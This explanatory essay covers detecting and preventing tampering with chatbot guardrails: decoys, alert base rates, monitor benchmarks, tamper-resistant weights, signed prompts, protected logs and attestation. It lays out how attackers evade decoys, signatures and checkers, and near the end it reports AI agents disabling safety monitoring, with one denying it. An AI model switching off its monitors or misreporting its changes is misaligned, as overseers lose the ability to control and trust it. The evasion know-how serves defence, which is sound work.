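Suppose the furniture shop keeps ten logins in a settings file, two of them fake. An intruder who has never heard of decoys may try all ten and is certain to set off the alarm. Another intruder knows that the file contains fakes but not which they are. If he tries one login, he has a 20% chance of setting off the alarm, and if he tries three, the chance is

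1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) ≈ 53%.

He can keep the risk low only by leaving most of the real logins alone. A third intruder, who knows which two are fake, can use the other eight without risk.

A thief who knows how honeywords work still can't pick out the real password if the fakes are good. Defenders should likewise assume that attackers know their methods, and keep secret only which items are decoys.

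A defender could even announce that it uses decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think this may help, but they expect decoys to become less effective if defenders reveal details such as which product they use or where they have placed it. An intruder who leaves after reading the announcement does no damage, but also triggers no alert and may come back by another route. Tracebit's nine traps didn't include a truthful notice that decoys were in use, so its figures don't show whether one would deter an agent as the warning in the prompt did.

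None of these experiments involved people probing a public chatbot. They risk little by setting off an alarm, since they can often open another account. A warning will probably deter them less than it deters an intruder who has spent weeks getting into a network and could lose that access with one mistake.

### Varying and replacing decoys

An operator can make decoys harder to pick out by using several kinds. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of recognising each kind. If the operator plants four copies of one kind, the attacker has a 50% chance of recognising them all. If the operator plants four different kinds and the attacker's chance of recognising each is independent, that probability falls to 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Shan and colleagues took a similar approach when they revised their defence, using several trapdoors and checking a random selection of neurons.

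In practice the chances are rarely independent. A company that buys all its decoys from one supplier may get four products with the same flaw, and an attacker can buy and study the same products.

Replacing decoys regularly helps against an attacker who has learned about particular ones, such as a former employee who remembers which login was fake, but it does little against someone who has learned to recognise that type of decoy. Tracebit expects its published research to enter the data that companies use to train new models, and it has already found that more capable models are harder to deceive. It concludes that defenders will have to keep testing and revising their decoys. This means continuing work for the furniture shop's staff, who have to record each new decoy, keep backup programs and their own AI agents away from it, and check that its alarm works.

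Decoys also have to be tested against attackers who are trying to beat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Known-answer detection failed in much the same way, and HoneyTrap has not yet been tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

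The shop could hire two testers to attack a copy of its system. It would tell the first what kinds of decoys the system contains, but not where they are, and give the second the full list. If the first tester sets off an alarm before reaching the system prompt, the decoys can work even when attackers know what kinds to expect. The second tester will probably avoid every decoy, and the shop can learn from his route which parts of the system would be unprotected if the list leaked.

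## What does an alert prove, and what should follow it?

Even if the furniture shop's decoys pass these tests, its staff still have to decide how to respond to an alert. The right response depends on how likely the alert is to be real and what they would lose by acting on a false one.

### How often an alert is right

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Axelsson showed this for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He begins with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for every sick person who does.

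Bayes' theorem gives the same calculation for a chatbot:

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of conversations that are hostile, *d* is the share of hostile conversations that raise an alert, and *f* is the false positive rate.

Suppose again that 100 of a million conversations are hostile, so *p* = 0.0001. A classifier that catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1% raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alerts are real. A canary token that catches 30% of them and raises one false alert per million conversations misses 70 attacks, but about 97% of its alerts are real.

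The shop needs both the canary and the classifier. The canary would probably catch only one or two of the five attacks that got past the classifier, so its main use is to show staff where to look. Suppose a canary alert leads them to an account on which half the conversations are hostile. About 99% of the classifier's flags on that account would be correct, compared with 1% across the whole service, so staff could use them to find the attacker's other conversations.

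The absence of an alert is much less informative. If a canary raises no alert in a conversation, the chance that the conversation was hostile falls only from 100 to 70 in a million.

Axelsson's own example was a small network that records 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a system caught both and raised a false alarm on one event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to 58%. If it caught both but raised a false alarm on one event in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate.

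Modern AI monitors have the same problem. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, reports that its best monitor caught 95.4% of misbehaving agents with a false positive rate of 5.6%. About 60% of its alerts would be real if 8.1% of cases involved misbehaviour, as in the test set. If one case in 10,000 did, about one alert in 600 would be real. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a rate of 8% and calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its alerts are real. A monitor that missed 25% of bad cases could meet that standard with a false positive rate of up to about 2.8%. If one case in 10,000 were bad, the limit would be about 0.003%.

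Operators also need to check whether a false positive rate is measured per message or per conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if the monitor's score crosses the threshold at any step. If a filter flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless ten-message conversations.

Staff may stop trusting an alarm that is often false. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would distrust an alarm that was false half the time.

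### What each alert establishes

| Alert | What it establishes | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A canary token appears in a reply | The model disclosed hidden text in that conversation | A curious customer asked about its instructions |
| The model calls a decoy tool | The model attempted something its task didn't require, perhaps because of a prompt injection | The model chose the wrong tool |
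| A user takes the bait in a decoy conversation | The user is interested in the subject | The user is a nurse, a student or a novelist |
| Responses to test prompts change | The system is behaving differently, if the change is larger than chance would explain | The provider updated the model |
| Something opens a planted link | A person or a program obtained the address | A security scanner checked the link |
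| Somebody uses a planted key | Somebody obtained the key and tried it | An authorised tester found it |

None of these alerts is enough by itself to identify a culprit or a motive. Suppose somebody posts a review of a table and hides in it an instruction to call the decoy tool, and the chatbot reads the review whenever a customer asks about that table. Every resulting alert will come from an innocent customer's session.

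Even the use of a fake key can have several explanations. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, an essay by a network security engineer, gives three reasons an AI agent might take a fake key from a programmer's computer. The agent may have more access than it needs and collect the key while gathering background for its task. A prompt injection may have sent it to look for keys. Or somebody may have tampered with the agent's model or the software around it. The agent touches the same file in each case, so staff have to read its earlier steps to tell which happened.

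The technical details in an alert help only a little. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* lists what one popular service can report, including the visitor's network address, approximate location and software, and the time of contact. An address identifies a computer, which the attacker may have rented or broken into. In one of the article's examples, the alert shows the address of the company that hosts the decoy page, so the operator has to record the visitor's address separately.

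### Harmless contact with decoys

Zeltser considers planted links the noisiest decoys. Timing can help separate human visitors from automated programs that open links. Jericho Security's *Classify click false positives*, a guide for staff who review clicks on test emails, treats many clicks within seconds of delivery, or the same pattern of click times for several recipients, as signs of a scanner. These signs aren't conclusive, since a thief's script can be just as fast.

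A software update can also make a reliable decoy raise false alarms. In *Honeytoken alerts FP*, a discussion on Microsoft's technical forum in early 2023, administrators describe fake user accounts monitored by a Microsoft security product. One recalled that the alerts had always been accurate, and that authorised penetration tests had set them off. After a change to the product, alerts also went off when a program merely looked up a fake account. At another organisation, an inventory program scanned the whole staff directory three times a day and caused an alert each time. The administrator there found no way to exempt the program and said he had to turn the alerts off.

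A Microsoft employee said that only a search aimed at the fake account should raise an alert. He also said Microsoft was separating lookups from login attempts, so that customers could exclude one from alerts and keep the other. The login alert is more useful, because an inventory program has a reason to list accounts but no reason to log in to a fake one. Exempting the program from every alert would be riskier, since an intruder who took it over could then try to log in to the fake account unnoticed.

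*Honeypots for AI Agents* gives the example of a programmer on a shared computer who finds a fake key and tries it for a real task. The shop can reduce such accidents by giving its AI agents a separate computer and by recording when authorised tests will take place and from which accounts.

### Matching the response to the evidence

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the two extremes. Acting on every alert is costly because so many are false, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. The best response depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a response saves *B* pounds if the user is hostile and costs *C* pounds if the user is harmless. It is worthwhile on average if the probability of hostility is greater than

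*C* / (*B* + *C*)

If suspending a session would save the shop £500 when it stops an attacker and cost £20 when it stops a customer, the shop should suspend when the chance of an attacker is above 20/520, or about 3.8%. A classifier alert, with a 0.9% chance, falls below that threshold, but a canary alert exceeds it. Slowing the chatbot's replies might save £50 and cost 10p, which lowers the threshold to about 0.2%, so a classifier alert would justify it. These amounts are invented, and the shop would have to estimate its own.

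*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to the two extremes. A simple version would wait for further alerts about the same user. In the shop's example, each classifier alert multiplies the odds of hostility by 95 (0.95/0.01). If one user in 10,000 is hostile and the errors are independent, the probability that the user is hostile is 0.9% after one alert, 47% after two and 99% after three. But the errors often won't be independent. A novelist writing about a poisoning may set off the same filter repeatedly, and ten of those alerts are almost no more evidence of hostility than one.

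Logging takes few resources, so the shop can log every alert. After a weak alert, the shop might also slow the conversation or give a safe, general answer. If a canary token appears in a reply, the shop can suspend the session while staff read the conversation and decide whether to close the account.

When somebody uses a planted key, the shop should replace the real keys stored beside it without waiting to learn who used it. It should act quickly because, according to Zeltser, alerts from one common type of fake Amazon key can take two to 30 minutes to arrive. ENTER.CO reports that the four AI providers that disclosed incidents after the Dragos study all advised affected customers to replace any secrets in the leaked prompts.

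Staff should first repeat a failed test prompt, because replies also vary by chance. If it fails again, they should compare the system prompt with the approved copy. If the two differ, they should save the altered prompt and the access records before restoring the approved version, because restoring it first may destroy evidence of who made the change. They also have to block the access used to make the change, since someone who still has a working login can make the same edit again.

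An operator can often protect what is at risk before it knows who is behind an attack. Google Cloud describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy the reasoning ability of Google's Gemini models. Google's systems recognised the campaign while it was going on and protected the models' internal reasoning, although the purpose was only inferred from the breadth of the questions.

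### What a visible response gives away

A response that the attacker can see may reveal the trap. Suppose the shop suspends an account as soon as its user types a particular phrase from a decoy document. An attacker who suspects that one of 16 phrases is the trigger can type eight of them from one account and see whether it is suspended. He then knows which half contains the trigger. If he keeps halving the remaining phrases, he will find it in four tests and lose at most four accounts.

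The shop can make this harder by waiting a random number of hours before it suspends an account, or by suspending several accounts together. Delay is reasonable when the attacker is only talking to the chatbot, but not when he has a working password. PromptKeeper replaces a leaking reply with an ordinary one, which also hides the detection but somewhat inconveniences innocent users. Replacing a stolen secret reveals nothing until the thief next tries to use it.

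### Setting off alarms on purpose

An attacker who has found a decoy can also use it to waste the staff's time. If the attacker triggers 2,000 alerts a day and the staff can investigate only 20, chosen at random, they have about a 1% chance of reaching any particular real alert. Axelsson cites security advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past an alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and more likely to ignore another. An attacker could create the same conditions by triggering a decoy repeatedly for a week before touching anything real.

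An attacker may instead want to trigger the response. If the shop's software suspends every session in which the model calls the decoy tool, the hidden instruction in the table review could lock out every customer who asks about that table. If the software disables all the real keys when somebody uses a fake one, someone with only the fake key can take the chatbot offline. A prankster could also publish a planted link on a popular forum and let curious readers open it.

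Staff can limit the damage by grouping alerts that involve the same decoy, so that two thousand uses of one fake key count as a single case. Software should disable only the keys stored beside that decoy, and the shop should have replacements ready so that the chatbot keeps working. The shop should replace any decoy that has become public, since contact with it no longer proves much. If one document appears in many hijacked sessions, staff should remove the document rather than suspend the customers.

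### Is it fair to deceive users?

A decoy conversation may deceive customers whom the shop invited to ask questions, while a fake login in a settings file deceives only people who go through the shop's settings.

The case for deceiving suspects is that someone trying to obtain dangerous instructions has little claim to a useful answer, and that a refusal helps him improve his next attempt. A false answer that contains nothing harmful may prevent an injury, though it wastes the suspect's time.

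The main objection is that the operator often doesn't know who the suspect is. If the shop gave false answers to everyone the classifier flagged, it would mislead 9,999 harmless users to reach 95 attackers, about 105 for each attacker. If it gave false answers only after a canary alert, it would mislead about one harmless user for every 30 attackers. The deception is therefore much harder to justify after a weak alert, and most decoy conversations begin with one.

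The harm also depends on what the answer says. A vague reply about how wood ages wastes a few minutes of a customer's time, but a false reply about a drug dose could injure a nurse's patient. Customers who learn that the chatbot sometimes invents answers also have reason to doubt its true ones. The shop can avoid most of this harm by giving suspects true but general answers and putting false information only where no customer has a reason to look.

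It could also state in its terms of service that it monitors conversations for abuse and may limit its answers. This would warn users without revealing which items are decoys. But Radcliffe (2007), in *CyberLaw 101*, points out that a link at the bottom of a web page doesn't ensure that anyone reads the notice. A short message at the start of the chat would be better, though neither notice would excuse a dangerous falsehood.

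### Privacy, liability and entrapment

Lawyers and security specialists have written more about decoy computers than about decoy conversations, and mostly about American law. The law journal article *Honeypots: a sticky legal landscape?* notes that in most industrialised countries, unauthorised access to a honeypot should itself be a crime. That helps a company whose fake server attracts an intruder, but it is less relevant to a public chatbot, which customers have permission to use.

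Radcliffe, writing as a security practitioner and not as a lawyer, explains that under the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a company that runs a honeypot is a party to the communication, so it may record what a visitor sends unless it does so to commit a crime. An outsider needs consent, or must own the infrastructure and be protecting its service. By this reasoning, an American shop could record its own chatbot's conversations under the federal act, but an outside supplier running the decoy for the shop might need the users' consent.

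Legal risk is another reason for caution. Brown and Andel (2019), in *What's in your honeypot*, examine credible claims against honeypot operators under American federal and state privacy law, and possible liability to the people involved and to third parties. Burstein, in *Conducting Cybersecurity Research Legally and Ethically*, finds that the main legal obstacle for researchers is working out which of many complex statutes apply, rather than outright prohibition. He treats ethics as a separate question, since something legal may still be wrong.

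Moving a conversation to a decoy can create a privacy problem. *Honeypot refresher*, a message to a mailing list of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, describes lawyers' concerns that a proposed honeypot could draw sensitive traffic out of private networks without users' advance consent. A similar concern would arise if the shop sent suspicious conversations to another company's honeypot model, because they might include an innocent customer's address or medical details.

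The shop is British, so UK data protection law matters more to it than American statutes do. It needs a lawful basis for storing conversations that identify people, must tell them how it uses their data, and may keep the data only as long as it needs them. But an alert may arrive late. Cybernews reports that some of Dragos's planted links received visits months after a single request. The shop could delete the text of ordinary conversations after a few weeks and keep only a short record of each token, with the date, the route and an account number. It could still trace a late alert, but could no longer read what the user had written.

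Entrapment is a smaller risk for a private operator than many people suppose. Radcliffe describes entrapment under American law as a government agent inducing someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. It is a defence in a criminal trial, so a user can't sue the shop for it. The risk could be greater if the shop ran the decoy for the police.

In eWeek, the attorney Benjamin Wright advised operators to label a honeypot as private property that outsiders may not use, partly to discourage claims of entrapment. He also warned that an operator could be liable if an intruder used the honeypot to harm someone else. Real administrator's pages often carry such warnings, so the label needn't give away a fake one. It is harder to put this warning on a decoy conversation, because the chatbot has invited the user to continue. If the user accepts a bait question, staff learn what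 he did when prompted, but not whether he would have asked for anything forbidden on his own.

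## Why can guardrails still be altered unseen?

Some alterations never set off an alarm, so staff don't know to respond. The furniture shop can protect its guardrails more directly with signatures, approvals, logs and special hardware. These methods catch many changes that decoys miss, but they miss some too.

### Changes that touch no decoy

A decoy works because nothing legitimate uses it, but this also lets an intruder avoid it. The shop's chatbot has to load its real system prompt, so its code contains the location of that prompt and doesn't mention the fake one. An intruder who reads the code can open the real prompt without touching the fake. The shop could hide the difference by making its software load both prompts and discard the fake. But it would then have to exempt that software from the alarm, and an intruder who took over the software would be exempt too.

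Careless intruders are easier to catch. For example, a command that overwrote every prompt in Lilli's database would also have changed any planted fake prompt.

Administrators can get past decoys even more easily. The person who looks after the shop's chatbot may be allowed to edit the prompt, read the list of decoys, pause their alarms and delete log entries. If she pauses the alarms for maintenance, raises the refund limit and deletes the records of both actions, the shop has nothing to investigate. A thief with her login can do the same.

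Developers are least likely to notice changes to a model's guardrails when they have published its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that input and output filters are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. The developer can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw downloaded copies. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made it excessively flattering. It can't do that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

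### Safeguards trained into the weights

Some researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive alteration. Even if this worked perfectly, it would only make tampering harder, and the developer wouldn't learn that anyone had tried.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. It looks for weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

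λ₁ × average of *L*₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *L*₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. *L*₁ is low if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and *L*₂ is low if the unattacked model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set how much each term counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues weighted resistance four times as heavily as ordinary ability.

On multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, the undefended Llama 3 8B model scored 70.5%, where guessing would score 25%. The version defended with TAR scored 28.1% before any attack and 35.2% on average after 26 fine-tuning attacks, while models with the other defences recovered to at least 61%. TAR also reduced the model's score on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against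 the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

Later tests contradicted much of the TAR paper's main claim. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the original attacks five times each. For every attack, the model scored above 60% in the best run, close to the undefended model's score. They concluded that TAR had left the dangerous knowledge in the model but made it harder to reach. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, while the current version claims resistance to hundreds.

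Part of the problem was the use of averages. An attacker can try many times and keep the best result, so a defence that fails on average in one attempt out of five has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of failing at least once in five attempts. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

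Broader tests gave similar results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five with added defences. It scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. The TAR defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. About 0.08 of that loss came from answering in the wrong format.

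*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured models every 100 steps during an attack and multiplied safety by general ability at each point, so that a model couldn't score well by becoming useless. The TAR model ranked last of 11, with an average safety of 0.917 but an average ability of 0.144.

The furniture shop could damage a downloaded model's safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found, as Kaplan did, that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Added defences may be more useful against accidental damage than against a determined attacker. In a weaker attack, with only 2% harmful data, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but another model still scored 0.41 with Booster. The shop should therefore repeat its safety tests after any fine-tuning, whatever protection the developer claims.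 *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public documents that the leading developers of open models had rigorously tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon from the training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. To filter the data, software searched each document for terms on a list. The stricter version removed any document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the main training text. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

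The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the other defences in the study withstood. This is the best result so far for a downloaded model, but a well-funded group could run a far larger attack. This one took 17 hours on two graphics cards, and the models' original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack.

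Filtered models can still use dangerous information in the prompt. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined such information with fine-tuning. They point out that if an attacker can find the information with a search tool, the model may add little to what he could do by searching himself.

Filtering also suits only some guardrails. Casper and colleagues report that it seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. One attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, was ineffective. The furniture shop couldn't use filtering to enforce a refund limit, because filtering keeps a model from learning about a subject, and the limit is a rule about what the chatbot should do.

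Recent work questions whether resistance to fine-tuning is the right goal. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised attack success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights to get past its safeguards. A developer who publishes weights should therefore assume that some users will bypass the safeguards without the developer finding out.

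### Signing a system prompt

Operators have more control over a chatbot that they run themselves, because their software can refuse to load a guardrail that nobody has approved. The software can compare the prompt's hash with the hash of the approved version, and changing even one character of the prompt produces a different hash. But if the operator stores the approved hash beside the prompt, an intruder who edits the prompt can replace the hash too.

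A digital signature solves this problem. To make one, a person needs a secret number called a private key, but anyone can check it with a matching public key. Suppose the shop puts its system prompt, its filter's threshold and a version number in one file. After staff approve the file, a separate signing device calculates its hash. A real hash might be a number of up to 78 digits, but suppose this one is 4. The public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The device raises the hash to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which mathematicians write as

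4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The signature is 16. Whenever the chatbot's software loads the file, it calculates the hash again and checks it against the signature, using the public key:

16³ mod 33 = 4

Both numbers are 4, so the software accepts the file.

An intruder now changes the refund limit in the file from £200 to £2,000. The altered file has a hash of 5, but the signature still gives 4, so the software rejects the file, continues with the last approved version and alerts staff. To pass the check, the intruder needs a signature that gives 5. With numbers this small, they could try every possibility and find that 14 works, because 14³ mod 33 = 5. Real keys of this type are hundreds of digits long, which makes the search impractical.

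The software should compare the prompt file with the approved copy every time it loads the file. If it checked only once a night, an intruder could change the prompt in the morning and restore it that afternoon without being detected.

The intruder may still have ways around the signature. He could put back an old file that allowed larger refunds and still has a valid signature, so the software must also reject any version number lower than the current one. He could leave the file alone and change the code that uses it, for example by adding a sentence to the prompt after the check. He could alter a document that the chatbot consults or the description of a tool, unless the shop signs those too. A prompt injection doesn't change the file, so checking the signature won't detect it. If the shop rents its model, the signature doesn't cover the provider's weights either.

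Developers can sign weights too, but SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* quotes an OWASP warning that most models come without cryptographic signatures. The article describes PoisonGPT, an open model that the company Mithril Security altered to give false historical facts and uploaded to Hugging Face. It passed benchmarks and usually responded normally. A signature from the original developer would have let users tell that this wasn't the developer's file, but only if they had checked it against the right public key, because anyone can sign an altered model with their own key.

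### Two approvals and a protected log

A signature proves that somebody used the private key, but not that the change was a good idea. If the shop's administrator holds the key, she can sign her own £2,000 refund limit. The shop can prevent this by requiring signatures from two people, neither of whom can use the other's key. The software has to enforce this rule, because company policy alone may not be enough. For example, xAI's review process didn't stop the edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025.

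Even when a change needs two people's approval, they can conspire, or one can persuade the other to approve it without reading it. If each reviewer misses 20% of harmful edits and they work independently, about 4% get past both. If the second reviewer trusts the first, the figure stays close to 20%.

Honest reviewers can also approve a harmful change. Suppose both agree to add the sentence "Do everything you can to satisfy a customer who has received damaged goods," and the chatbot interprets this as permission to ignore the refund limit. Integrity checks will find no fault, because the signatures are valid and the prompt matches what the reviewers approved. Test prompts might reveal the problem if they include a customer who demands a refund above the limit.

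An append-only log helps staff find out later who made a change. The software can add new entries but can't edit or remove old ones. One way to make changes to the log detectable is to link each entry to the one before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the *i*th entry, *H* is the hash function and *hᵢ* is the hash stored with that entry. Suppose entry 57 records that the administrator paused the alarms. If she deletes it, the hash stored with entry 58 no longer matches, because the software calculated that hash partly from the hash of entry 57.

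An administrator who controls the whole log can change an entry, then recalculate every later hash to make the chain consistent again. The shop can prevent this by sending the latest hash every few minutes to a separate account that she can't edit. Any change she makes to entries older than the last hash sent will then create a mismatch. If she stops the log before she acts, the hashes stop arriving, so the separate account should raise an alarm when one is late.

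The shop should also keep the approved prompt, copies of the logs and the list of decoys in separate storage. This gives little protection if the same login opens both accounts. Even an intact log won't include changes the software never recorded, and it helps only if staff read it.

### Evidence that a filter ran

If another company hosts the shop's safety filter, the shop can't inspect the computer itself. Hardware attestation can provide evidence of which program the computer loaded. It uses a protected part of the processor, which holds a private key that the host shouldn't be able to extract. It works like this:

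1. The shop and the filter's supplier agree on the approved program, weights and threshold, and record their combined hash.
2. When the host starts the filter, the protected hardware calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The shop sends a new random number.
4. The hardware signs the hash together with that number, using its private key.
5. The shop checks the signature, the random number and the hash. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old answer.

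If the host has raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, the hash no longer matches, provided the measurement includes the threshold. If the filter reads its threshold from an outside file after it starts, the host can change that file without affecting the hash.

The shop also has to make sure its customers' messages reach the filter it has checked. Otherwise a host could run an approved copy for the test and send the messages elsewhere. To prevent this, the filter can sign a verdict for each message, and the shop's software can withhold any reply that lacks a signed verdict. But an intruder who controls that software could remove this requirement.

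Attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware and the company that made it. Even if both are sound, it shows only that the approved filter ran, not that it judged the messages well. If the filter catches 90 of 100 hostile requests, attestation won't reveal the ten it missed. The host's software may also give the filter the wrong text.

### Who checks the checker?

Each of these protections relies on something to do the checking, and an attacker can tamper with that instead. He can replace the public key in the chatbot's software with his own and then sign any prompt he likes, or he can change the checking code to accept every signature so that he doesn't need a key.

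An AI system can tamper with its own guardrails. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had switched off safety monitoring, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026). OpenAI didn't require such monitoring when evaluating its weaker models, which left a gap that stronger models could use. The company has since instructed its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable the monitoring. It is also working on a rule that would automatically stop any job without a valid safety case, a document specifying the monitoring the job needs.

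The furniture shop can apply the same principle by making its chatbot stop, or switch to a simple order form, unless the checker confirms that the guardrails are in place. Otherwise, a disabled checker looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. The shop should also prevent the chatbot and any AI agent that edits its code from changing the checker or its exemptions. It shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of its changes, because one of OpenAI's agents denied removing the monitor.

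Giving control of the checker to an outside company makes secret changes harder, because an attacker then has to deceive or take over two organisations. If an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling each one in a given year, and those risks are independent, the chance of controlling both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But if both use the same login service, and the attacker has a 1% chance of taking it over, the chance of controlling both is at least 1%, or 25 times as high. The outside company therefore needs its own logins and administrators for its control to be independent.

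The outside company can still be wrong about which prompt the chatbot is using. If the shop's administrator sends the company a clean copy while the chatbot runs a different prompt, every check will pass. The company should therefore also send its own test prompts through the public chat window.

The company's own staff might also make mistakes, accept bribes or lose their logins. The shop can limit the damage by letting the company read the guardrails and raise an alarm, but not edit them. A corrupt checker could then hide someone else's change but couldn't make one.
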